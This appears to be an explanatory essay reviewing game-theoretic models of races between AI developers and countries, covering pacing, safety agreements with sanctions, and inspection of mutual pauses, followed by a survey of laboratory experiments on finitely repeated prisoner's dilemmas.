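Developers that want to slow down usually hope to continue once it is safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from a full stop to a maximum, and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research or in public institutions, rises at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. The firms face no danger as long as the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

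Suppose again that a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 4% and lowers its rival's by 2%. The threshold rises at half the maximum speed, and the monthly risk is the same however far above the threshold the firms go. When they start level and at the threshold, the outcome depends on that risk:

| Monthly risk above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | They race, and lasting pacing is not an equilibrium |
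| Between 1% and 2% | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above 2% | Pacing is an equilibrium, but a plan to race in every situation is not |

The 1% boundary comes from comparing mutual racing with mutual pacing. Each firm's profit grows by 2% a month if both race and by 1% if both pace. When the risk is below 1%, both firms prefer mutual racing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and they would refuse to sign an agreement to pace even if somebody offered to enforce it. However, the model includes only the firms' profits, and a disaster could harm many other people. A government that cared about those people would have to impose a limit that neither firm wanted.

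If the risk is above 2%, a firm that is ahead would rather wait at the threshold for a while than race, even if its rival never slows down. By waiting, the leader gives up 2% a month in growth but avoids a greater danger. This rules out a plan to race in every situation, but level rivals may still race. If A and B are level and B races, A can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger then depends only on B's technology. When the paper adds a delay before firms can see each other's progress, mutual racing from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the risk.

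When the risk is between 1% and 2%, the firms can sustain pacing with the same threat as in the game with a random ending, to race forever if the other firm stops pacing. If the risk is 1.5% and the firms discount future profits at 3% a month, pacing is worth 50 months of current profit to each firm, and mutual racing is worth 40. Neither firm needs an outside party to punish its rival, but each must believe that the other intends to pace.

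The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already above the threshold, cooperating means pausing and accepting the danger until safety research catches up. In this example, they will do so if catching up takes less than about ten months. If it takes longer, both prefer to race, even in the equilibrium that supports pacing from a safer start. Developers that wait too long may therefore lose their incentive to cooperate.

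Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If the threshold rose at 90% of the maximum speed, the boundaries would drop from 1% and 2% to 0.2% and 0.4%. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the risk is higher or the firms are more patient.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the paper discussed earlier, pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms hide their newest systems until release. Hidden systems produce neither profit nor danger before release in this model, so it leaves out accidents during internal use.

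At a risk of 1.5% a month, the firms in the example can sustain pacing if systems stay hidden for up to about 31 months. At 1.1%, they can do so only if systems stay hidden for five months or less. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. If the risk is below 1%, pacing is not an equilibrium even with full openness, and if it is above 2%, the firms can sustain pacing however long systems stay hidden.

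Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by hosting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems. The evaluator wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, since the rival's response would be punishment enough. But if a company could dismiss the evaluator just before starting to race, its commitment would be only a pledge, so the access would have to be hard to withdraw, or rivals would at least have to learn immediately that it had ended.

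### How bad the disaster must be

The formula from Abraham and colleagues compares the shared loss from accelerating with what a country can gain by accelerating alone. That gain shrinks if coming second is nearly as good as coming first, or if speed barely improves the chance of winning.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, it either wins or destroys everyone. If disaster is k times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement above this threshold, but that each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

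Roussel and colleagues turn the question round. They fix the chance of disaster from racing at 15% and ask how costly the disaster must be before a state prefers to pause. Their formulas give two thresholds for states of equal ability. A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at the lower one. At the higher one, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. The costs in the table are multiples of the value of winning safely:

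| Situation | Cost needed for a stable mutual pause | Cost needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and speed matters a great deal | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the result is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, and speed matters a great deal | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the harm from disaster falls between the two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, and each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. This range is very wide in the first row, where a government could regard disaster as eight times as bad as victory is good and still race if it expected its rival to.

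At the same 15% risk, the essay's formula would require a cost of 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the first row. The figures differ because in the essay nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, so both sides give up the prize. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes development slower and safer, and each state still has an even chance of winning. Rivals are therefore more likely to accept a delay that preserves their chances than a permanent ban.

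Unequal ability makes a mutual pause harder. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with other conditions as in the first row. The leader will pause alone once the cost of disaster is about 1, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.7. A pause by the leader alone may still be useful. If only the first arrival matters, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% in simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), close to the 27% for a mutual pause.

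Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure how a government would weigh disaster against losing to a rival, which the model depends on. The two governments may also weigh these outcomes differently.

Countries can also sustain restraint when the shared danger is too small to remove the dilemma. Abraham and colleagues let countries earn money from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose these earnings match the standard example, so each country earns 3 points a round if both pace themselves and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 5. Reaching AGI first is worth 10, reaching it second is worth 2, and the shared cost of racing is 1. A country that paces itself has a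 one-in-four chance of reaching AGI before a racing rival. If both countries threaten to race forever after any breach, they can sustain pacing as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half.

If coming first is worth 100 instead of 10, that chance must be above about 79%. The prospect of a larger prize can therefore end cooperation even if AGI seems no closer. Abraham and colleagues stress that each country must also be able to verify what the other is doing for the threat to work.

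### When a larger disaster gives no reason to wait

All these arguments for restraint assume that a developer can make disaster less likely by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* drops that assumption and compares deploying AGI now with letting a rival deploy it now. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The developer that deploys it loses 1 point for deploying and gains 10 if it is safe, while a disaster takes 1,000 points from each side. If developer A deploys, its expected payoff is 8 − 1 − 200 = −193. If its rival B deploys instead, A's expected payoff is −200. A therefore deploys, although it expects a large loss either way.

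The 200 points of expected loss appear in both calculations, so they cancel out. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting is valuable there because the rival is also likely to wait, whereas in this AGI race the rival's deployment is already certain.

The danger can even become a reason to race. Suppose A believes that its own AGI has an 81% chance of being safe, compared with 80% for B's. Deploying first then reduces A's expected loss from disaster by 10 points, as much as the entire prize is worth. The more A fears a disaster, the more this small difference matters to it. If B likewise believes that its own AGI is slightly safer, both will race to reduce the risk of disaster. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also race when the market is large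 enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Binding commitments can improve the outcome in some settings of that model.

These models differ from Fudenberg and Koh's mostly in how rivals respond to restraint, and each may be right at a different stage of the same race. Two companies with years of work ahead can respond to each other's restraint, but a company that believes its rival will deploy tomorrow has little reason to wait.

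### Adding a known last round

These models all differ from the textbook finite game. Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues allow only one choice, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive at random, and the firms in both models by Fudenberg and Koh face no deadline. The models therefore don't contradict the result about the finite game, but they give reason to doubt that it applies to AI, because racing may not always be the best move in the final round.

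In the standard example with a known last round, a shared danger can make mutual pacing an equilibrium even in round ten. This happens if both developers lose 3 points whenever either one races, as in the earlier coordination game. They can then pace in all ten rounds without any outside penalty and get 30 points each, though racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

Now suppose that round ten offers a decisive lead, so a developer that races alone gets 12 points before the shared cost instead of 5. After the cost it keeps 9, more than the 3 it would get by pacing. Racing is also better if the rival races, so both race in round ten and each gets −2. Cooperation can still last through the first nine rounds, because in each of them pacing is the best reply to a rival that paces, whatever happens in the tenth. Developers that pace for nine rounds and race in the tenth get 27 − 2 = 25 points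 each. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would unravel back to round one.

A shared danger can thus limit the breakdown of cooperation to the rounds in which the temptation to defect outweighs the danger. An enforceable limit would then be needed only in round ten, where it would raise each developer's total from 25 points to 30. The developers would have to agree on the limit before that round began, so they would need to recognise in time which round would bring the stronger temptation.

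## Models that add sanctions and inspection

Detecting and punishing breaches takes resources, which the earlier calculation of the minimum fine left out. A developer may prefer to leave punishment to others if punishing a cheat would slow its own work. If inspection takes more resources than a pause is worth, two rivals may drop an agreement to pause even though neither has broken it.

### Developers that can sign a safety agreement

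*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race of 100 steps between two developers. In each round, a careful developer gives up 1 point for safety precautions and completes one step, while a careless developer gives up nothing and completes 1.5 steps. The winner gets 10,000 points, or half of that if both finish together, and the two also share a small market income during the race. A careless developer risks an accident that would erase its earnings, but the accident doesn't harm its rival or let the rival win instead.

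If the risk of an accident is 60%, two careful developers earn about 51 points each per round, and two careless ones about 31. A careless developer that meets a careful one earns 61 on average and leaves its rival with less than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only while the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, two careless developers do better than two careful ones because they finish sooner. Above it, developers in the model become careful without any rule. If careless developers complete s steps a round, the two limits are roughly 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

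Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers and calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails. Each developer tends to copy the strategies of others that earn more, and occasionally tries one at random. Developers don't reason backwards from the end of the race, and every strategy stays the same throughout, so nobody can plan to cheat only at the end. The model can therefore show whether honest developers outcompete cheats, but not whether a sanction would prevent cooperation from unravelling before a known last round.

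Before the race, two developers can agree to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only signatories can be punished for carelessness. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the other signs, otherwise careless; punishes cheats |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
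| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |
| Careful outsider | No | Always careful |

Punishment slows the cheat, from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5 in the main example, but it also slows the partner that punishes. If the partner loses 0.3 steps a round, it still completes 0.7 and beats the cheat, but if it loses a whole step, it stops and the cheat wins. In a second version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheats, so the partner loses no speed.

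Han and colleagues compare this arrangement with a rule that punishes every careless developer, whether or not it has signed anything. The table shows which behaviour prevails:

| Risk of an accident | No rule | Rule for everyone | Sanctioned agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Often careful if punishment is cheap and effective | Careless |
| 33% to 78% | Careless | Often careless if punishment is expensive | Mostly careful |
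| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Careful |

The agreement's advantage is clearest in the lower part of the middle range. At a 60% risk, it produces less carelessness than the universal rule for most combinations of punishment costs. At 75%, both work. The agreement does well because punishers are careful only with partners that have also signed, so an open risk-taker can't exploit them. It earns about 31 points a round against a punisher, while two punishers paired with each other earn 51 each.

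When the risk is below 33%, Han and colleagues regard carelessness as useful innovation and a universal rule as over-regulation. But they judge this only by the two developers' payoffs. If an accident could also kill people outside the race, few of those people would accept a 30% risk for faster progress, and the freedom not to sign would be a serious defect.

### What happens without the sanction

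Without punishment, the agreement is only a pledge, and cheats can take over. In a population of honest signatories, each earns 51 points a round when the risk is 60%. A cheat signs but skips precautions, and earns 61 because its partner still takes them. Others copy the cheat until everyone signs and nobody takes precautions, which leaves each with 31. A risk-taker that openly refused to sign couldn't have started this, because honest signatories don't take precautions with non-signers. Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential to the good outcomes in their model.

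Punishment by other developers can also disappear over time. While nobody cheats, a signatory that never punishes earns as much as one that would punish cheaters, so non-punishers can spread by chance until cheating becomes advantageous again. An outside institution avoids this problem, but the model omits the cost of running it.

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) suggests that developers could punish a rival that cheats by refusing to share knowledge with it, damaging its reputation so that it struggles to recruit staff, or even attacking its computers. The paper also warns that national sovereignty has made treaties on climate and fisheries difficult to monitor and enforce.

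### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer might keep its pledge even if nobody could punish it for cheating. The economist Li Gan calculates what this would achieve in an illustrative scenario with three laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). When the laboratories race, each puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. The 18-month and 75% figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

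If a rule bound all three laboratories, they would do best for themselves by cutting capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The same progress would then take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one laboratory makes this cut, the other two reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. A milder cut to 10% lowers the risk to 68% if one laboratory makes it and to 52% if all three do.

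Each of the three racing laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole advantage of finishing earlier. It would accept another month of delay only if that month reduced the danger 33 times as much as the three would require under a common rule. A laboratory that held back would also gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

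Safety audits without a speed limit, like those in the accord of September 2026, leave the same incentive in place. In the model, if every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%.

Even perfect enforcement can't make a developer keep promises that conflict. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to cap one laboratory's monthly risk of catastrophe and delay its progress by no more than 12 months. In the scenario, the laboratory has 30 months in total, and its safety research must reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario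 assumes, but Gan finds one that can at 69%. The paper assumes that the laboratory obeys, and it uses a fixed deadline in place of a rival. Gan (2026) makes the same assumptions in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which is about whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety.

### How quickly a rival catches up with a paused leader

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. Learning closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, relying mostly on its own research near the end. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. These two figures imply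 that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from learning from the leader.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows why catching up takes longer than the original lag. Let u be the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops. The catch-up time divided by the original lag is then

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

This equals 1 if the follower learns nothing from the leader and 2 if the follower gets four fifths of its progress from learning (u of about 3.9).

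Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause would begin with twice the research speed of one that started on the first day. The follower could then close the same capability gap in 8.61 months, or in 5.74 months if it started 24 months into the pause.

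The response window is the time the leader has to discover a secret programme and act before the follower overtakes it. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which the main example sets at zero. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, cooperation required a detection lag below a certain limit. In this model, the tolerable lag shrinks as the pause continues. A system that finds cheating within ten months is fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

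### How much inspection deters cheating, and who will pay for it

Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 point and strategic control another 4, which the countries share equally unless one gets ahead in this way and takes all 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 points from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 points.

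In this model, when inspectors report a secret programme, the other country restarts its own, which leaves each with 1 point. The cheating country is not fined. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1 point by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Deterrence sets a minimum level of inspection. If inspectors find a secret programme in time with probability q, cheating earns 3.2 × (1 − q) + q on average. This is no more than the 2.5 points from complying if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Let w be the response window in months and m the average number of findings per month while a secret programme is running. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

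m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

With 12 months to respond, the monthly detection rate m must be about 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Halving the response time doubles the required m.

A mutual pause gives each country 1.5 points more than a race. Gan assumes that inspection takes 27 × m points from each country, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The minimum m needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough inspection to deter cheating takes away more points than the pause adds.

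| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough inspection | Payoff to each country after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing would give each country 1 point, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date when the countries can sustain the pause. Even before then, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race, so inspection makes a pause possible but does not guarantee it.

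This level of inspection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Catching 90% of cheats would require inspection about six times as intensive from the first day, which neither country would pay for.

### Why a pause can end before its end date

In Gan's model, at the first review after month 18.9 of a 36-month agreement, both countries would rather stop paying for inspection and race. The agreement is still legally in force, neither country has broken it, and the gap in capability is the same as when they signed. But the follower's computing power has grown, so a secret programme could now overtake the paused leader in less than 6.89 months, and inspection that would deter this is no longer worth its price. Cheating by the leader doesn't set the 18.9-month limit, because Gan assumes that the follower would always have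 12 months to respond to it.

The agreement therefore has an effective last round long before its formal one, and both countries can calculate the date in advance. Cooperation need not unravel from there, because at each earlier review pausing is still the best reply to a rival that pauses, as in the coordination game described earlier. But Gan solves each review separately and keeps the value of cooperation fixed. In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27% if it lasts 12 months, to 7% if it lasts 24, and to 2% if it lasts 36. Countries that expect a pause to end early would gain less from it and spend less on inspection, which could make it end even earlier.

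The date also depends on the terms of the agreement and on the technology:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
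| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a pause safer without making cheating more attractive. The simulations suggest it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, so Gan lowers the assumed risk from 10% to 6.8%. When inspection costs half as much, the scheduled end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, because a programme that started any later could not catch up before the leader restarted.

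The AI Futures Project has proposed a 60-month pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes or schedule an earlier restart.

### How far to trust the numbers

All these dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection without evidence about how governments value survival or control, and other plausible choices give very different dates. If the game uses the risks from Gan's own simulations, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 points. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The countries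 can sustain the pause only from then until month 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, they can sustain it for only about three days at the assumed cost of inspection.

The model treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in the simulation a leader that waited all 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first. The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once either country finishes. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it finishes too, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%.

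Inspectors in Gan's model never make a false accusation, and both countries believe what they report. The model's cost of inspection includes the resources it uses but not the military or commercial secrets it might reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build inspection methods that highly capable AI cannot defeat.

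Accurate reports are of little use if nobody can act on them. *Against racing to AGI* points out that verification only informs the other side, while enforcement changes what a party can gain by cheating. It finds few concrete proposals for enforcement and mentions severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Gan relies on the rival to enforce the agreement by restarting, which needs no court but works only if the rival can restart quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that countries can easily abandon an agreement that relies on verification, but that this also lets the other side respond to a breach immediately.

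The models of the safety agreement and the pause each include only two parties. Han and colleagues report that their earlier work on larger races reached similar conclusions, except that the range in which developers are careful without a rule disappears as the number of developers grows. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five. Gan's model of a pause leaves out any third country that could keep advancing while the first two inspected each other.

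Rivals of nearly equal strength have even less time to respond. If the follower is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, it can catch up 4.4 months after the pause begins. At the assumed cost of inspection, the two countries could not sustain a pause at all, though they could begin one if inspection cost half as much.

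## Experiments with people: last rounds, promises and penalties

Researchers have run experiments with finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas since 1950, when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play one. Later subjects have mostly been students who play for money and know which round is the last. Most neither defect from the first round, as backward induction predicts, nor cooperate to the end.

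In these experiments, cooperating corresponds to pacing, and defecting corresponds to racing. A game is all the rounds that two people play together. Subjects usually play many games, each with a new partner.

### Two early experiments that seemed to disagree

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 German students play 25 games of ten rounds each. In each round, each player earned 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the other player lost 50.

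The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first game, only 2 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then both defected for good once either had defected. In the last five games, 96% of pairs did so. But the students also learned to defect sooner. On average, they intended to defect in round 9.2 in game 13 and in round 7.4 by game 25. (Selten and Stoecker counted a plan never to defect first as round 11.) The average in the last game differed widely between groups, from round 5.5 in one group of six to round 9.0 in another.

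These figures are partly estimates, because a student whose partner defected first never revealed when they would have defected themselves. In these cases, about a third of the total, the researchers estimated the timing from the students' written reasons or from their reported expectations and past behaviour.

Kreps and colleagues showed that rational players may cooperate until near the end if they suspect that a partner reciprocates. Selten and Stoecker object that this theory predicts such behavior from the first game, whereas their students took about a dozen games to reach it. Most students did not simply value cooperation more than money, since they gave it up when the end was near, but three cooperated through the last round on principle.

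Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple learning rule instead. A player whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time, and a player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, because the partner might have gone on cooperating. In a large population, the balance between these two tendencies determines when players end up defecting, and a small change in it can have a large effect. In one of their calculations, nearly all defection begins in the last three rounds if players whose partners defected first plan to defect earlier 26.4% of the time, but in the first three rounds if they do so 26.5% of the time. In a small group, the rule eventually eliminates cooperation, though this may take a very long time.

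Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a change in the opposite direction. In one part of their experiment, 14 subjects played 20 games of ten rounds. On average, the first defection came in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

Andreoni and Miller mainly wanted to test the theory from Kreps and colleagues, so they varied what subjects could believe about their partners. Some subjects knew that there was a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and for others the chance was 0.1%. Another group changed partners after every round, for 200 rounds, and so could not build a reputation. Cooperation was most common among subjects with a 50% chance of meeting the computer and least common among those who changed partners, as the theory predicts. But even those who changed partners kept cooperating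 some of the time, with no decline as the rounds went on. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic, so a suspicion that one's partner will reciprocate is often correct.

### Why beginners cooperate less and experts defect sooner

Embrey and colleagues explain how both experiments can be right. They reanalysed the original data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects in total. These included the one by Andreoni and Miller, one by Friedman and Oprea, one by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, and Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*. Each entry in the table shows the change from the subjects' first game to their last:

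| Experiment | Rounds in a game | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in the last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, one of two sets of payoffs | 4 | 44% to 32% | 25% to 8% | 2.0 to 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea, largest gain from defecting | 8 | 43% to 67% | 23% to 3% | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Friedman and Oprea, smallest gain from defecting | 8 | 50% to 87% | 30% to 23% | 3.1 to 6.1 |
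| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 36% to 86% | 14% to 0% | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 61% to 93% | 22% to 7% | 3.2 to 7.4 |

In the longer games, experience made people more cooperative at the start and less cooperative at the end. Embrey and colleagues trace this to two kinds of learning. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round, or until their partner defects, and defect from then on. In the earlier experiments, 52% of play in the first game fitted such a strategy, compared with 79% in the last.

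The average round of first defection mixes two effects of experience. Suppose a subject always means to defect from round five but at first often slips and defects sooner. As the slips disappear, the first defection comes later on average, although the subject's plan is no more cooperative. Experienced players also gradually plan to defect earlier, because the best reply is to defect one round before the partner. Among pairs who both cooperated in round one, defection did come earlier with experience.

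In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects what they expected their partners to do and found the answers generally accurate. Subjects also expected cooperation to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one. These findings make it harder to attribute cooperation in early rounds to a failure to foresee how partners will play later.

### Payoffs matter more than the number of steps

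People might cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back from a distant last round. Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation, that players have more to gain from cooperating in a longer game, while a player who stops cooperating at the first betrayal still loses out in only one round.

To measure this, they compare a plan to defect throughout with a plan to cooperate until the partner defects. They calculate how likely the partner must be to follow the cooperative plan for it to do as well as constant defection. Let H be the number of rounds. Let g be what a lone defector gains compared with mutual cooperation, and ℓ what a lone cooperator loses compared with mutual defection, both as multiples of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The required probability is

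ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g)

In the standard ten-round example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so a player needs to assign only about a 6% chance to the partner cooperating conditionally.

The new experiment used 212 students at New York University, who each played 20 or 30 games. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the difficult version they got 87 and 5. Some students played four rounds and others eight:

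| Version | Required probability | Cooperated in round one, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round one, games 16–30 | Cooperated in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would require the same probability. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, even though one has twice as many rounds. So longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Quicker detection would have a similar effect for developers, because it divides the same contest into more rounds.

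Favourable payoffs made no difference in the last round, where about 97% of experienced players defected in every version, but they did slow the unravelling of cooperation. In the easy eight-round version, the most common round of first defection, apart from round one, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Overall cooperation rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, which on its own would suggest that people learn to cooperate, but it fell back to 52% by the thirtieth.

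Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate many more games. In the easy eight-round version, more than 80% still cooperated in round one after 1,000 games, though the rate was slowly falling. In the other versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. When they gave the same simulated students from the easy version the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs must have made the difference.

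The model also supports Radner's idea that players may settle for nearly the best result. In the easy eight-round version, many students defected later than would have been most profitable, but they lost very little by doing so. In the difficult version, constant defection was clearly the most profitable strategy, and it became the most common one.

### A month of play

An afternoon of thirty games may be too short to show the level at which cooperation settles. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited people online and had them play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays. Of the 113 people who started, 94 completed the experiment, playing an average of 375 games each. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected,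 the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1.

For about a week, the first defection came earlier from day to day, as in the previous experiments, but then its timing stabilized. Over the whole month, players cooperated in more than 84% of rounds.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to a minority who would not defect first. From day 7 on, 36 of the 94 players cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games. From day 2 on, they earned less than the others every day. Asked afterwards, some mentioned fairness or their partners' welfare, while others thought cooperation would benefit them in the long run. Other players started out the same way but gave up. One wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again", and described defecting in round ten, then in round nine and finally in round eight.

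The payoffs show why the majority stopped shifting their first defection to earlier rounds. Suppose 40% of partners never defect first and the other 60% defect from round nine. A player then does best to defect from round eight, earning an average of 48 points a game. But if the 60% defect from round seven, defecting from round six earns 44 points, while waiting until round ten earns 44.8. The extra rounds of cooperation with the 40% are then worth more than avoiding being defected on first by the others.

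In simulations by Mao and colleagues, defection began earlier and earlier in a population without steady cooperators until it reached round one, while a population with 40% steady cooperators remained stable for 4,000 games. The threshold was about 10%, which matches a simple calculation. If everyone else always defected, cooperating until round ten would beat constant defection only when more than 10% of partners were steady cooperators.

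Embrey and colleagues found that removing the most cooperative students from their simulations made only a limited difference. The disagreement may partly reflect the conditions of the longer experiment. Its payoffs favoured cooperation, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again, though they never knew whom they were facing. Players also made a partial fresh start each day, with cooperation in round nine about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before.

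Even in this unusually cooperative population, only 15% to 20% of games had no defection. The steady cooperators kept the early and middle rounds safe, but most players expected, correctly, that somebody would defect before the end.

### Unknown endings and fast reactions

Hiding the last round increases cooperation when the game has distinct rounds. In Dal Bó's experiment, people who knew they would play exactly four rounds cooperated 21% of the time. When each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another, so that games still lasted four rounds on average, they cooperated 38% of the time. Cooperation also failed where the theory of random endings predicted it would. With a one-in-two chance of another round, both players cooperated in almost 19% of cases when the payoffs made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and in less than 3% when they did not.

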